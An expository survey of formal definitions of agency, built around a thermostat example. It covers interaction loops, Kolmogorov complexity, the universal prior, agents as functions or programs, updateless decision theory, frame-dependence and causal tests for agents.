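# Formal definitions of agency and behaviour: functions, programs and complexity

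## Inputs, outputs and the length of programs: the basic concepts

An agent is a system that takes something in from its surroundings and acts on them, usually to achieve some goal. People and animals are the standard examples of agents, and a stone rolling down a hill is the standard example of a non-agent. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) describe agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and they find roughly this view in biology, philosophy and the study of complex systems. This description is hard to apply to a thermostat, which takes in a temperature and switches a heater to keep a room near a target, because it is unclear whether the thermostat has a goal or is just a switch. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the thermostat a stock example of this puzzle.

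Formal definitions of agency are attempts to settle such cases with mathematics, or at least to identify what the disagreement is about. On one view, an agent is a function that assigns an action to each possible history of the system. On another, it is a program that computes such a function, so two systems with the same behaviour can still differ as agents. Several other definitions compare lengths of description, for instance by testing whether a goal explains a system's behaviour more briefly than its mechanism does.

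Nearly all of this work draws on the same two pieces of theory. The first is a minimal model of a system that exchanges signals with its surroundings, familiar from reinforcement learning (the study of how systems learn to act from rewards). The second is algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

### The interaction loop

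Suppose time runs in steps. At each step, the system receives an input, or observation, and gives an output, or action. Its surroundings then produce the next input. The *history* is the sequence of inputs and outputs so far. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) use this setup in *Agents and Devices* and assume that everyone agrees which system is under study.

The thermostat's inputs are *cold* and *warm*, and its outputs are *heat* and *off*. One possible history is *cold*, *heat*, *warm*, *off*, *cold*, after which the next item is an output.

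A *policy* is a function that gives, for every history, the next action or a probability for each action. An *environment* is a function that gives, for every history and action, the next observation or a probability for each observation. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) gives definitions of this kind and requires only that there be at least two possible actions and at least one possible observation. The system moves first in that paper, but here the input comes first, which suits a thermostat better and makes no substantive difference. We write π(a | h) for the probability that policy π gives to action a after history h, and μ(o | h, a) for the probability that environment μ gives to observation o after history h and action a.

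The working thermostat's policy is to heat after any history that ends in *cold* and be off after any history that ends in *warm*, regardless of anything earlier. Only four deterministic policies depend on at most the latest reading: this one, its reverse (which heats warm rooms), and the two constant policies, always *heat* and always *off*. The constant policies describe broken thermostats and will be useful later.

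Most policies depend on more than the latest input. One example is a thermostat that waits for two cold readings in a row before it heats. Over the first three steps there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible sequences of readings, and a deterministic policy picks one of two outputs after each, which makes 2^14 = 16,384 policies. Over ten steps there are 2,046 sequences and 2^2046 policies.

That count used only sequences of readings, not the thermostat's outputs. This is harmless for a deterministic policy, because the policy and the readings together determine the outputs. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, therefore define their agent function on sequences of inputs alone. If actions are chosen partly at random, past inputs no longer determine past outputs, so the history has to list both.

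The environment here is the room. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the same example with a target of 70°F. The room warms when the heater is on and cools when it is off. The thermostat influences the temperature but cannot control how fast the room heats or cools. Russell and Subramanian split an environment into hidden states, a rule for how the states change, and a filter that turns each state into an input. The room's real temperature is the state, and the filter turns both 65°F and 69°F into *cold*. A description by histories alone includes the inputs and outputs but not the hidden state.

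*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines a policy as deterministic if it always gives probability 1 to one of the actions, and an environment as deterministic if it always gives probability 1 to one of the inputs. In a room where one step of heating always brings *warm* and one step without it always brings *cold*, the thermostat repeats the cycle cold, heat, warm, off forever. Suppose instead that the room is draughty, so that heating brings *warm* with probability 0.9 and turning the heater off brings *cold* with probability 0.8. Starting from *cold*, the continuation heat, warm, off, cold then has probability 1 × 0.9 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.72. In general, the probability of a history is the product of the probabilities that the policy and the environment give at each step.

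Some histories then have probability zero. In the deterministic room, the working thermostat never receives *warm* twice in a row. Its policy still has a value for that history (*off*), and for every other history this room never produces. A policy therefore contains much more than any single run of the system can show.

The loop contains no goal, and it presupposes a boundary between the system and its surroundings. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues point out that one could draw the boundary around a thermostat in several ways. If it included the heater, for example, the output would be warm air instead of a switch position.

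### Kolmogorov complexity

A string made of 01 repeated a thousand times is twice as long as a record of a thousand fair coin tosses written in zeros and ones. Yet a few words describe the first string completely, while there is probably no better way to describe the second than to list all thousand results.

To make this exact, we need to fix what counts as a description. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin all took descriptions to be computer programs. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007) names them as the founders of the field in the 1960s. A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, is an idealised computer with a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape to read and write on. Some Turing machines are *universal*, meaning that they can imitate any other Turing machine when given a coded description of it. Ordinary programming languages have the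 same power if memory is unlimited.

Fix one universal machine U, the *reference machine*. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x and stop:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

One technical condition is that no program may be the beginning of another, so that the machine can find the end of a program without a marker. A program that prints a string x can meet this condition by containing x and a record of its length. If x has n bits, such a program needs about n + 2 log n bits plus a constant (logarithms are to base 2), so K(x) is never much more than the length of x.

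The shortest program that prints a string can be much shorter than the string itself. To print a short pattern 1,000 times, a program needs a short loop and the number 1,000, which takes about ten bits to write down. A million repetitions would need only about ten bits more. The regularity doesn't have to be visible. The digits of π look patternless, but Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) note in *Algorithmic Information Theory* that a short fixed program can print the first n of them when given n.

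A counting argument shows that coin tosses rarely produce a record that a noticeably shorter program can output. There are 2^1000 possible records of a thousand tosses, but fewer than 2^980 programs shorter than 980 bits, because there are fewer than 2^980 bit strings that short. These programs can therefore account for fewer than one record in 2^20, or about one in a million. Almost every string is about as complex as it is long, and regular strings are exceptions.

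Often the interesting question is how complex a thing is for someone who already has something else. The *conditional complexity* K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when it receives y as free extra input. From the complexity of the pair, K(x,y), one also gets a measure of how much two strings have in common, their *shared information*:

K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y)

Suppose a thermostat is in a room where somebody opens and shuts the windows so erratically that a thousand readings are as patternless as coin tosses. Let x be the list of readings and y the list of outputs. Each list has a complexity of about 1,000 bits. But K(y|x) is tiny, however long the lists get, because the rule "heat if cold, otherwise off" turns x into y. Describing both lists takes hardly more bits than describing one, so they share about 1,000 bits of information. If the thermostat is broken and stuck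 on *heat*, y is the same word repeated a thousand times, and the two lists have little more in common than their length.

Shared information, as defined by the formula above, is symmetric up to a constant. It is the same whether the outputs follow the readings or the readings follow the outputs, and both are true in the earlier example of the deterministic room.

### Changing the reference machine

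All of these numbers depend on U, but the *invariance theorem* bounds the difference between machines. For any two reference machines U and V, there is a constant c such that K_U(x) and K_V(x) differ by at most c for every string x.

The proof is to take the shortest program for x on V and put in front of it a program for U that translates V's language into U's. The result is a program for x on U, longer than the original by the length of the translator, which is the same for every x. The same argument with the machines swapped gives the bound in the other direction. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, compares the trick to a self-extracting archive, a compressed file that includes its own decompression program.

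A "universal" machine here must be able to imitate any other machine by adding a number of bits to its programs that is fixed for each machine imitated. The invariance theorem holds for machines of this kind, and reference machines are always chosen to be of this kind. The ability to imitate every machine is not enough by itself. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) describes a machine that runs a program only if the program is written twice in a row. This machine can still imitate every other, but it doubles the complexity of every string, so the increase is not bounded by any constant.

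The constant matters less as strings get longer. Suppose the translator takes 5,000 bits. For a record of a million coin tosses, that is a negligible half a percent. For the thermostat's rule, which might fit into a few dozen bits, it is enough to overturn any comparison. Grünwald and Vitányi call the theory inherently asymptotic for this reason. It is informative about how complexity grows along ever longer strings, but saying only that a particular string has complexity 17 does not mean much.

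At the extreme, one can build a universal machine on which any chosen string has complexity 1, as Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) acknowledge in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*. They regard such machines as pathological, since the string would have to be wired in beforehand. They assume a "natural" machine without extreme biases, but concede that no rigorous definition of "natural" exists. The lack of a definition seems tolerable when the objects are large, but it is harder to accept in the theory of agency, where many test cases are as small as a thermostat.

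### Why K has no algorithm, and what remains possible

No program computes K(x) for every x. Suppose one did. We could extend it to go through all strings in order, compute the complexity of each, and print the first string whose shortest program is longer than n bits. The extended program would have a fixed part, say 10,000 bits, plus the bits that specify n. If n is one million, specifying it takes about 40 bits even in a wasteful code, so the program would be about 10,040 bits long. But it would print a string that, by construction, no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. Shen notes the similarity to Berry's paradox, in which the phrase "the smallest natural number that cannot be defined by twelve English words" defines that number in twelve words.

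Upper bounds on K(x) can be computed, even though K(x) itself cannot. A program that contains x and prints it gives the first bound. To lower it, we can run all shorter programs for a hundred steps each, then a thousand, then ten thousand, and so on, noting the length of any program that stops with x as its output. The shortest length found so far is the current bound, and it eventually reaches K(x). No test can show when this has happened, because a shorter program that is still running might yet stop and print x. If there were such a test, K would be computable. Ordinary file compression gives cruder upper bounds more quickly, and most practical estimates of K rely on it.

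Any proof system that proves only true statements has a limit on the lower bounds it can prove for the complexity of particular strings. For standard arithmetic or set theory and most natural choices of machine, Shen roughly estimates this limit at no more than 100,000 bits. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity far above that, but these theories cannot prove it. One can prove that a large object is simple by exhibiting a short program that produces it, but the claim that an object's complexity exceeds the limit can only be overwhelmingly likely, not proved within the system.

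### The universal prior

We can also use program length to weigh hypotheses before seeing any evidence. The *universal prior* gives every computable hypothesis some weight, and more to those with shorter programs. A program of ℓ bits gets the weight 2^−ℓ, so each additional bit halves the weight.

For these weights to behave like probabilities, their sum must not exceed one. The condition that no program is the beginning of another ensures this. If every string were a program, the sum would be infinite, because the two strings of length 1 have weight 1/2 each, the four strings of length 2 have weight 1/4 each, and so on, so that each length adds one. To see why the condition works, suppose the machine reads fair coin tosses instead of a program. The chance that the tosses begin with a given program of length ℓ is 2^−ℓ. Since no program begins another, the tosses can never begin with two different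 programs. The weights are thus probabilities of events that exclude each other, which sum to at most one. For a machine whose only programs are 0, 10, 110 and 111, the sum is exactly one: 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.

Rathmanner and Hutter present the prior as a compromise between two old maxims. Epicurus held that one should keep every explanation that fits the facts, so the prior gives none of them zero weight. It gives the most weight to the simplest explanation, which William of Ockham preferred.

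Suppose an observer has watched a thermostat for a thousand steps. The programs "heat when cold" and "heat when cold for the first thousand steps, and when warm from then on" both fit everything observed so far, but the second needs extra code to specify the number and the switch. If that code takes 20 bits, the second program's weight is about a millionth of the first's.

Orseau and colleagues use the prior in this way for what they call *devices*, systems described directly by their input-output mapping and not by a goal. If an observer predicts with the weighted mixture of all computable devices, and the real system is deterministic and has a program of 50 bits, the mixture assigns the whole sequence of actual outputs a probability of at least 2^−50, however long the history. Each step at which the mixture gives the actual output a probability of one half or less at least halves the probability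 of the sequence, so there can be at most 50 such steps.

The guarantee has the same weakness as the invariance theorem, since a constant of c bits in program length becomes a factor of up to 2^c in the weights. Only a long history makes this factor negligible, so the choice of reference machine has become a point of dispute where people use the prior to rate agents.

### From strings to policies

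Kolmogorov complexity is defined for finite strings, but a policy has a value for each of infinitely many histories, so even the thermostat's policy can't be written out as a finite table. A policy has a complexity only if some program computes it. Following Grünwald and Vitányi's definition for functions in general, K(π) is the length of the shortest program that takes any history and any required precision and returns the probability of each action to within that precision. For the thermostat, this program is very short. Most policies have no such program, because there are more policies than programs, and for them K(π) is undefined (or infinite, if one prefers). Upper bounds are also harder to find for policies than for strings. One can check a shorter program for a string x by running it and comparing its output with x, but no finite number of trials can confirm that a shorter program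 agrees with the thermostat on every history, so the agreement has to be proved. The shortest program for the policy also need not be the one the thermostat runs.

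## The agent as a function from histories to actions

The simplest formal definition of an agent identifies it with its policy. On this view, two systems that give the same outputs after every history are the same agent, whatever they are made of. A thermostat with a bending metal strip and one with a microchip are the same agent if both heat after *cold* and switch off after *warm*. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defines the agent as a policy, without qualification.

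Russell and Subramanian introduced the term *agent function* for such a mapping in the 1990s and deliberately left out everything inside the agent. They argued that we should be concerned primarily with what an agent does, not whether it thinks. Some of their colleagues believed that a system could do the right thing without planning or reasoning, and a definition that required either would have ruled out that view in advance.

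Their way of scoring agents gives a stronger argument. They define a utility function as a score for the sequence of states that the environment passes through. The environment responds only to the agent's outputs, so the agent affects this sequence only through its agent function. Two systems with the same agent function therefore get the same score in every environment, under every utility function. Anyone who cares only about what happens outside the system has no reason to distinguish them. The argument leaves out the cost of running the system. If the microchip uses more power than the metal strip, the difference affects the score only if the power bill is part of the environment.

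The agent function depends on how fast a system computes, because time passes during the computation. Russell and Subramanian let a system that is still computing output a null action, which counts as doing nothing. A thermostat that responds to every reading two steps late therefore has a different agent function from one that responds immediately, even if both eventually give the same response to each reading.

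### No output depends on a later input

An agent function gives one output at a time. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, also works with whole sequences. He describes an environment by the probability of a sequence of inputs to the agent, given the sequence of the agent's outputs, and calls the description *chronological* if no input depends on later outputs. His earlier *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* contains a version in which the probabilities may sum to less than one, which allows for programs that run forever without producing their next symbol. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the same kind of object for both an environment and an agent's policy.

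For an agent, write P(a₁…aₙ ‖ o₁…oₙ) for the probability that the system outputs a₁…aₙ when someone feeds it the inputs o₁…oₙ. The causality condition is then

Σ P(a₁…aₙ₊₁ ‖ o₁…oₙ₊₁) = P(a₁…aₙ ‖ o₁…oₙ)

where the sum runs over all possible last outputs aₙ₊₁. The left side is the probability of the first n outputs when the inputs run one step further. The condition requires that this extra input make no difference. A thermostat that heats today only if tomorrow's reading will be *cold* violates it.

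The double bar is needed because ordinary conditional probability would give the wrong answer. Suppose a thermostat in the draughty room from the previous section tosses a fair coin to choose its first output. Heating brings *warm* with probability 0.9, and turning the heater off brings *warm* with probability 0.2. If the next reading is *warm*, the chance that the coin chose *heat* is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82. The reading is evidence about the output only because the output influenced it. If someone feeds in the readings by hand, the chance stays at one half whatever the next reading is. The causality condition is about this second case.

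*Agent policies from higher-order causal functions* (Wilson, 2025) derives the condition that an action cannot depend on the observation that follows it from a requirement of consistency, rather than from an assumption about time. The requirement is that there be exactly one consistent outcome in every possible environment. In the deterministic room where heating always brings *warm* and not heating always brings *cold*, a thermostat whose output depended on the resulting reading could violate this requirement. If its rule is to heat when the resulting reading is *cold* and be off when it is *warm*, no output is consistent with the rule. If its rule is the reverse, both outputs are. More generally, if a system's action were a for the observation o and a′ for a different observation o′, then in an environment that responds to a with o and to a′ with o′, both outcomes would be consistent, which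 breaks the requirement.

Wilson's agents consist of a memory, a rule that picks an action from the memory, and a rule that updates the memory. He counts two agents as equivalent if they produce the same results from every starting point in every environment. He shows that each class of equivalent agents corresponds to exactly one function of a kind that physicists use to study causal order. The results he compares include the new contents of the memory, so equivalent agents can differ only in how they would update their memory after actions they never take. His definition is much finer than the agent function, because it counts two thermostats with the same outputs but different notes in memory as different.

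### A behaviour that turns into another behaviour

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, build the causality condition into their definition of a *transducer*, which is a system's externally visible behaviour without its internal state. A transducer consists of a probability distribution over the system's possible current outputs and a rule that takes the output just given and the next input, and returns a new transducer describing the behaviour from then on. A later input can't influence an earlier output because the output has already happened when the input arrives.

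The working thermostat needs two transducers, which can be called H and W:

- H outputs *heat*. After *cold* it becomes H again, and after *warm* it becomes W.
- W outputs *off*. After *cold* it becomes H, and after *warm* it becomes W again.

Each line refers to the other, without the starting case that an ordinary recursive definition would have. McGregor and colleagues justify this using *coinduction*, a method for defining and reasoning about objects with infinite internal structure. They say they could have reached the same results without it, but they like how closely it follows the idea of moving one step at a time.

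A thermostat that waits for two cold readings in a row before heating needs three transducers. Two of them output *off*, but after the next cold reading, one becomes a transducer that still outputs *off* and the other becomes one that heats. Two systems can therefore have the same current output and still differ in behaviour.

McGregor and colleagues prove that the transducer and the description by whole sequences are equivalent by translating each into the other. Conditioning the whole-sequence description on what has happened, as in Bayes' theorem, gives the next transducer. They also apply this to mixtures. Suppose a box contains equal numbers of working thermostats and thermostats stuck on *heat*, all of them heating, and someone draws one at random. At the first warm reading it switches off with probability one half, and its response reveals which kind it is. Suppose instead that a single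 thermostat tosses a coin at its first warm reading and either works normally or sticks on *heat* from then on. The probabilities agree at every step, so both cases are the same transducer. The function is the same whether the probabilities come from an observer's ignorance about a system or from randomness inside it. Hutter uses this in the other direction when he writes a random environment as a weighted collection of deterministic ones.

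### How many policies there are

A thermostat with two readings and two outputs has 2^14 = 16,384 deterministic policies over three steps and 2^2046 over ten (see the previous section). Only 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 of the three-step policies depend only on the latest reading, even if the rule may change from step to step.

These figures count sequences of readings. If we count full histories, which also include the thermostat's outputs, there are 2 + 8 + 32 = 42 histories over three steps and so 2^42 functions, more than four trillion. These functions produce only 16,384 different behaviours, because for any given function, 28 of the 42 histories contain an output that the function itself rules out, such as *off* after *cold* for the working thermostat. Changing the function's value on those histories has no observable effect. The transducer definition avoids this problem because its rule for the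 next transducer covers only outputs with positive probability. The view that systems are the same agent when they give the same outputs after every history is therefore slightly too strict, and should cover only the histories that the system's own outputs allow.

The count also depends on whether input or output comes first. In McGregor and colleagues' setup, the system gives an output before it receives any input, so three steps involve 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 free choices and allow 128 deterministic policies. Ten steps involve 1,023 choices, compared with 2,046 when input comes first.

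Nearly all of the 2^2046 policies take about 2,046 bits to state, by the same counting argument as for records of coin tosses. Over twenty steps, the typical policy takes more than two million bits. The thermostat's rule is one of the rare policies that can be stated in far fewer bits.

Observation is also slow. A single run of ten steps shows ten of the 2,046 outputs and leaves 2^2036 deterministic policies possible. To see all the outputs, someone would need to reset the system and run it 1,024 times, once for each sequence of ten readings. Twenty steps would take over a million runs. The function that supposedly is the agent is well defined, but for most systems nobody could write it down or check it in full.

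### Choosing the whole function at once

If the agent is a function, it is natural to choose the function as a whole rather than individual actions. Hutter describes two ways to find the best agent for a known environment. One is to go through all policies and keep the one with the highest expected reward, which is possible in principle if inputs, outputs and lifetime are finite, because there are then finitely many policies. The other is to work backwards from the last step, choosing the best action after each history on the assumption that all later choices will also be the best ones. He shows that both methods lead to the same actions, so choosing actions one at a time in this way amounts to choosing the whole function.

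Wei Dai, who proposed *updateless decision theory*, gave an example in which it does not. In this theory, an agent chooses the response to its input that would be best across all the situations it cares about, without using the input to narrow down which situation it is in. In Dai's example, someone copies an agent and numbers the two copies 1 and 2. Each copy learns its own number and picks A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match.

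In the original version of the theory, each copy looks at its own number and works out what would follow if the program they share responded to that number with A, or with B. Copy 1 therefore needs to know what its choice implies about copy 2. If choosing A implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, and both options appear to earn nothing. If choosing A implies that copy 2 chooses B, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses A, and both options appear to earn $10. In either case copy 1 is indifferent and may as well pick A. But copy 2 runs the same program and reasons the same way, so it also picks A and they get nothing.

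Dai's revised version, called UDT 1.1, sets the number aside at first and compares complete mappings from numbers to choices:

| Choice if numbered 1 | Choice if numbered 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two mappings from numbers to choices are equally good, and the program breaks the tie by a fixed rule, such as taking the first in its list. Each copy looks up its own number only after selecting a mapping. Both copies have selected the same mapping, which gives different choices for their different numbers, so each gets $10. Two copies that ignored their numbers and tossed coins would each get $5 on average.

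Hutter's equivalence doesn't extend to this case because the program's responses to 1 and to 2 both take effect in the same world, and neither copy's history contains the other's choice. The payoff depends on the pair of responses, so neither response has a value of its own. In Hutter's setting, each output happens at one point in one history and later inputs reflect its consequences, so working backwards can take everything into account.

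The original version can succeed if one gives the program suitable beliefs about how its responses are related, for instance that copy 2 will choose B whatever copy 1 does. But whoever supplies those beliefs has already worked out which mapping is best, which was the problem to solve.

The view of agents as functions treats the two bodies in this example, which have to coordinate but can't communicate, as a single agent that receives two inputs. The coordination problem then becomes an ordinary choice among four options. This depends on the copies having the same program and the same preferences. Dai had no comparable solution for agents that differ in either, and he suspected that there might be no general one.

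### Swapping the agent and the environment

Some critics object that the function leaves out a system's inner workings, so a lookup table would be as good an agent as the program it imitates. This section is about another objection, that there is no function until someone has decided where the system ends.

In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) define an agent as a policy and credit Russell and Subramanian with the idea. They remark that the definitions of agent and environment are symmetric, so swapping the set of actions with the set of observations turns every agent into an environment and vice versa.

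In the example of the deterministic room, the thermostat gives *heat* after *cold* and *off* after *warm*, while the room gives *warm* after *heat* and *cold* after *off*. Both are simple functions of the latest signal, and someone who saw only the two rules, with neutral labels for the signals, could not tell which belonged to the thermostat.

Hutter had noticed this symmetry in 2003. In his model, the reward "somewhat" removes it, because the reward is a part of the input that the agent has to maximise and the environment does not. He has the environment supply the reward because people will eventually be the environment of the agents he has in mind, and they want to decide what is good. So the asymmetry comes from a goal that someone adds to the model, not from the functions.

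Abel and colleagues define an agent's *empowerment* as how much its actions influence what it later observes, and its *plasticity* as how much its observations influence what it later does. They speculate that an input-output system is an agent if and only if both are greater than zero. This excludes a thermostat stuck on *heat*, because its readings don't influence its output. But they also prove that the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, and vice versa. So if a working thermostat has both, the room does too, and by their criterion the room is also an agent.

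Defenders of the function view can accept all this. Russell and Subramanian regard an agent as any physical entity that one wishes to view in terms of perceptions and actions, so they never claimed to have a test that counts thermostats as agents but not rooms. The function is meant to determine whether two things already known to be agents are the same agent.

The boundary also affects whether two agents count as the same. Suppose two thermostats have identical switches, but one is wired to a strong heater and the other to a weak one. If the output is the switch position, they have the same function and are the same agent, but if the boundary includes the heater, the output is warm air and they are different agents. Whether a policy is deterministic can depend on the boundary too. A thermostat that consults a random number generator has a random policy if the generator is inside the boundary,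 but a deterministic one if the generator is outside, because its numbers are then just another input. This matters for any theory that ties goals to determinism, as a theorem by McGregor and colleagues does.

### Four conditions that depend on a frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* extends this objection from the boundary to agency as a whole. Abel and colleagues take four conditions for agency largely from a 2009 paper by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde. An agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice that isn't determined by the system. A *reference frame* is a full set of these four choices.

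Besides the thermostat, their case for the boundary uses the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. The stick can belong to the person or to the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. They admit that the boundary may look like a different kind of condition from the others, since drawing it just picks out which system is under discussion, so they do not want the argument to rest on the boundary alone.

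To illustrate the source of an action, they contrast a bird that flaps its wings with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. The wall does something in a loose sense, but the cause is external. The source is harder to identify for a thermostat. In a model with only two variables, the room temperature and the switch, the thermostat seems to determine the switch's position from the temperature. In a model that also contains the householder who set the dial, one could trace the switching back to her. The householder example is not theirs, but it fits their claim that the answer depends on which variables the model contains.

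On goals, they consider a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°. One can say its goal is to keep the room at 20°, just as one can say a rock's goal is to roll down a hill. Dismissing such goals as meaningless requires a further principle, for instance that a goal counts only if it is simple or if attributing it is useful. They regard the choice of this principle as part of the frame.

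Whether an agent is adaptive depends on what counts as a change. The working thermostat gives different outputs for different readings but always follows the same rule, so it is adaptive if any change of output counts and not adaptive if only a change of rule counts.

If all four choices are independent and each can go either way for the thermostat, then the thermostat is an agent in one frame and not in another, as Abel and colleagues conclude. They describe their argument as philosophical, and they neither define a frame exactly nor give a proof.

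The argument seems right that all of these judgements require some choice, but its claim that the choices are arbitrary is less convincing. The speed of a train also depends on a frame of reference, but physics has exact rules for converting speeds between frames, and some quantities are the same in all frames. Nothing comparable exists yet for frames of agency. There are signs that it might be possible, since the thermostat stuck on *heat* is not adaptive under either way of counting changes. Abel and colleagues also suggest preferring the frames with the most predictive or explanatory power, which would make the choice less arbitrary.

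### Looking for the boundary in the world

The most direct response to the objection would be to find the boundary instead of choosing it. Martin Biehl attempts this in his doctoral thesis, *Formal Approaches to a Definition of Agents*. He starts from a multivariate Markov chain, a set of variables that change together in steps, where the probabilities for the next step depend only on the present one. No part of the chain is labelled as agent or environment. Biehl then looks for patterns in which every part makes every other part more probable. These patterns may extend over several variables and several steps.

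His measure compares the probability of the whole pattern with the product of the probabilities of its parts, usually as the logarithm of their ratio. Suppose there are three cells, each of which is on half the time. Cells 1 and 2 always agree, and cell 3 is independent of both. The pattern "1 and 2 are on" has probability 1/2, while the product for its two parts is 1/4. The ratio is 2, which gives an integration of one bit. Adding "3 is on" to the pattern lowers its probability to 1/4. Splitting this larger pattern into three single cells gives a product of 1/8 and an integration of one bit, but splitting it into the pair and cell 3 gives a product of 1/4 and an integration of zero. Biehl takes the smallest value over all possible splits, so the pair forms an entity but the three cells together do not.

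Biehl regards the usual interaction loop as too restrictive because it assigns a fixed set of variables to the agent. A creature that crosses a grid of cells occupies different cells at different times, and in some runs of the same chain it may never appear. Patterns can represent such a creature. Biehl also defines actions and perceptions for any set of entities, however it is obtained, and shows that these definitions match the usual ones when the entities come from the interaction loop.

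This removes the need to draw a boundary around the agent, but someone still has to choose the chain's variables and how long a step lasts. If we treated cells 1 and 2 as a single variable with two values, the pattern "both on" would have no parts to make each other more probable. An entity in this sense need not be much like an agent. For example, the parts of a stone that lies on the ground for a year make each other very probable. Biehl also requires agents to act, perceive and have goals, so the measure of integration only identifies candidates.

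### Acting differently if actions had different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) takes the boundary as given and proposes a test to separate agents from everything else with inputs and outputs: an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would be the same size if the pipe were wider, but a firm that sets a price to maximise its profit would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

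Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can try to go left or right, but with probability 0.25 it slips on ice and goes the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it tries to go left, with probability 0.30. If an experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, these two probabilities swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will try to go left. It will also try to go left if the cheese odds stay the same but the ice changes so that it slips with probability 0.75.

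To make this exact, Kenton and colleagues divide a causal model into two layers. Ordinary variables describe what happens, such as the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a *mechanism variable*, which describes how it depends on the others. The chance of slipping and the mouse's rule for choosing are both mechanism variables. An experimenter sets the mechanisms one by one and records which of the others respond. The mouse counts as an agent if its rule responds to changes in the ice or the cheese. In an experiment with many trials, a change to a mechanism applies to all of them, so the mouse has time to learn, whereas a change to an ordinary variable applies to a single trial after the learning is over, so the mouse can't adjust.

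Suppose a thermostat's heater cools the room when it is on. An existing thermostat would still turn the heater on after every cold reading and make the room colder, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the heater, they would probably have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction in reinforcement learning. The training process is an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, while the finished policy, which no longer changes, generally is not. They consider it an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

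This definition breaks the symmetry between agent and environment without adding a reward to the model by hand. An ordinary room responds to the heater in a fixed way, which does not change when someone replaces the thermostat's rule. The test also has an advantage over tests that rely on a single run of behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), which proposes a purely behavioural measure, suggests that interventions of this kind might separate a system's true goals from goals that merely happen to predict its behaviour in the situations so far.

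But the test has three requirements. Someone has to choose the variables, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on this choice. Abel and colleagues quote this remark in support of their own thesis. There also has to be a definite procedure for measuring and setting each variable, including the mechanisms. This is easy in a simulation, but it is not clear how one would set the mechanism behind a person's preferences. Finally, the system has to find out about the change. A mouse that had no chance to learn the cheese's new position would keep going right and fail the test.

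A thermostat could keep track of which output has been followed by *warm* and use that output whenever it gets cold. In a normal room it would settle on *heat*, and in a room with a reversed heater it would settle on *off*. Over complete histories, it has the same function in both rooms. It seems to adapt only if we separate the learning period from what follows and call the later rule its policy. The complete function therefore determines how the thermostat would respond to a reversed heater, provided that its inputs reveal the reversal. Similarly, an ordinary thermostat's function determines that it would keep choosing *heat*. But a thermostat's function cannot determine whether its designers would have built it differently for a reversed heater, because their knowledge of the heater is not among its inputs. Answering that question requires redrawing the agent's boundary to include the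 designers, which gives a different function.

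## The agent as a program, and what behaviour reveals about structure

Two thermostats can compute the same function in different ways. Suppose each receives ten readings and then stops. One runs a short rule that turns the heat on if the latest reading is *cold* and off otherwise. The other stores a table with a row for each of the 2,046 sequences of readings possible within ten steps, and looks up the row that matches. They give the same output after every sequence, so if an agent is a function, they are the same agent. But they are different *agent programs*, which are programs that compute a policy on some machine.

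The table needs far more memory and, if the thermostat searches it row by row, more time. The two programs also respond differently to damage. Suppose the rule fits into 30 memory cells, the table uses one cell per output, and each cell has a one in 10,000 chance of failing on a given day. The probability that no cell fails that day is 0.997 for the rule and 0.81 for the table. But a failed cell in the table affects only the output for one sequence, whereas a failed cell in the rule might make the thermostat heat every warm room. The rule is also easier to change. To make the thermostat heat warm rooms, someone could edit one word of the rule but would have to rewrite every row of the table.

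Some people think agency depends on differences like these. On their view, a system is an agent because of how it arrives at its actions, for instance by predicting the results of its options and picking the one it prefers. They would say that a lookup table with the same outputs only imitates an agent.

### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian define an agent by its function but argue that designers should compare programs, since those are what they control. Their *architecture* is a fixed interpreter. At each time step it takes the program's internal state and the latest input, runs the program for a limited number of instructions, and returns a new internal state and an action. Each program l on an architecture M produces an agent function, written Agent(l, M). They call a function *feasible* on M if some program produces it there. Many computable functions are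 not feasible, because no program on M can produce their outputs on time.

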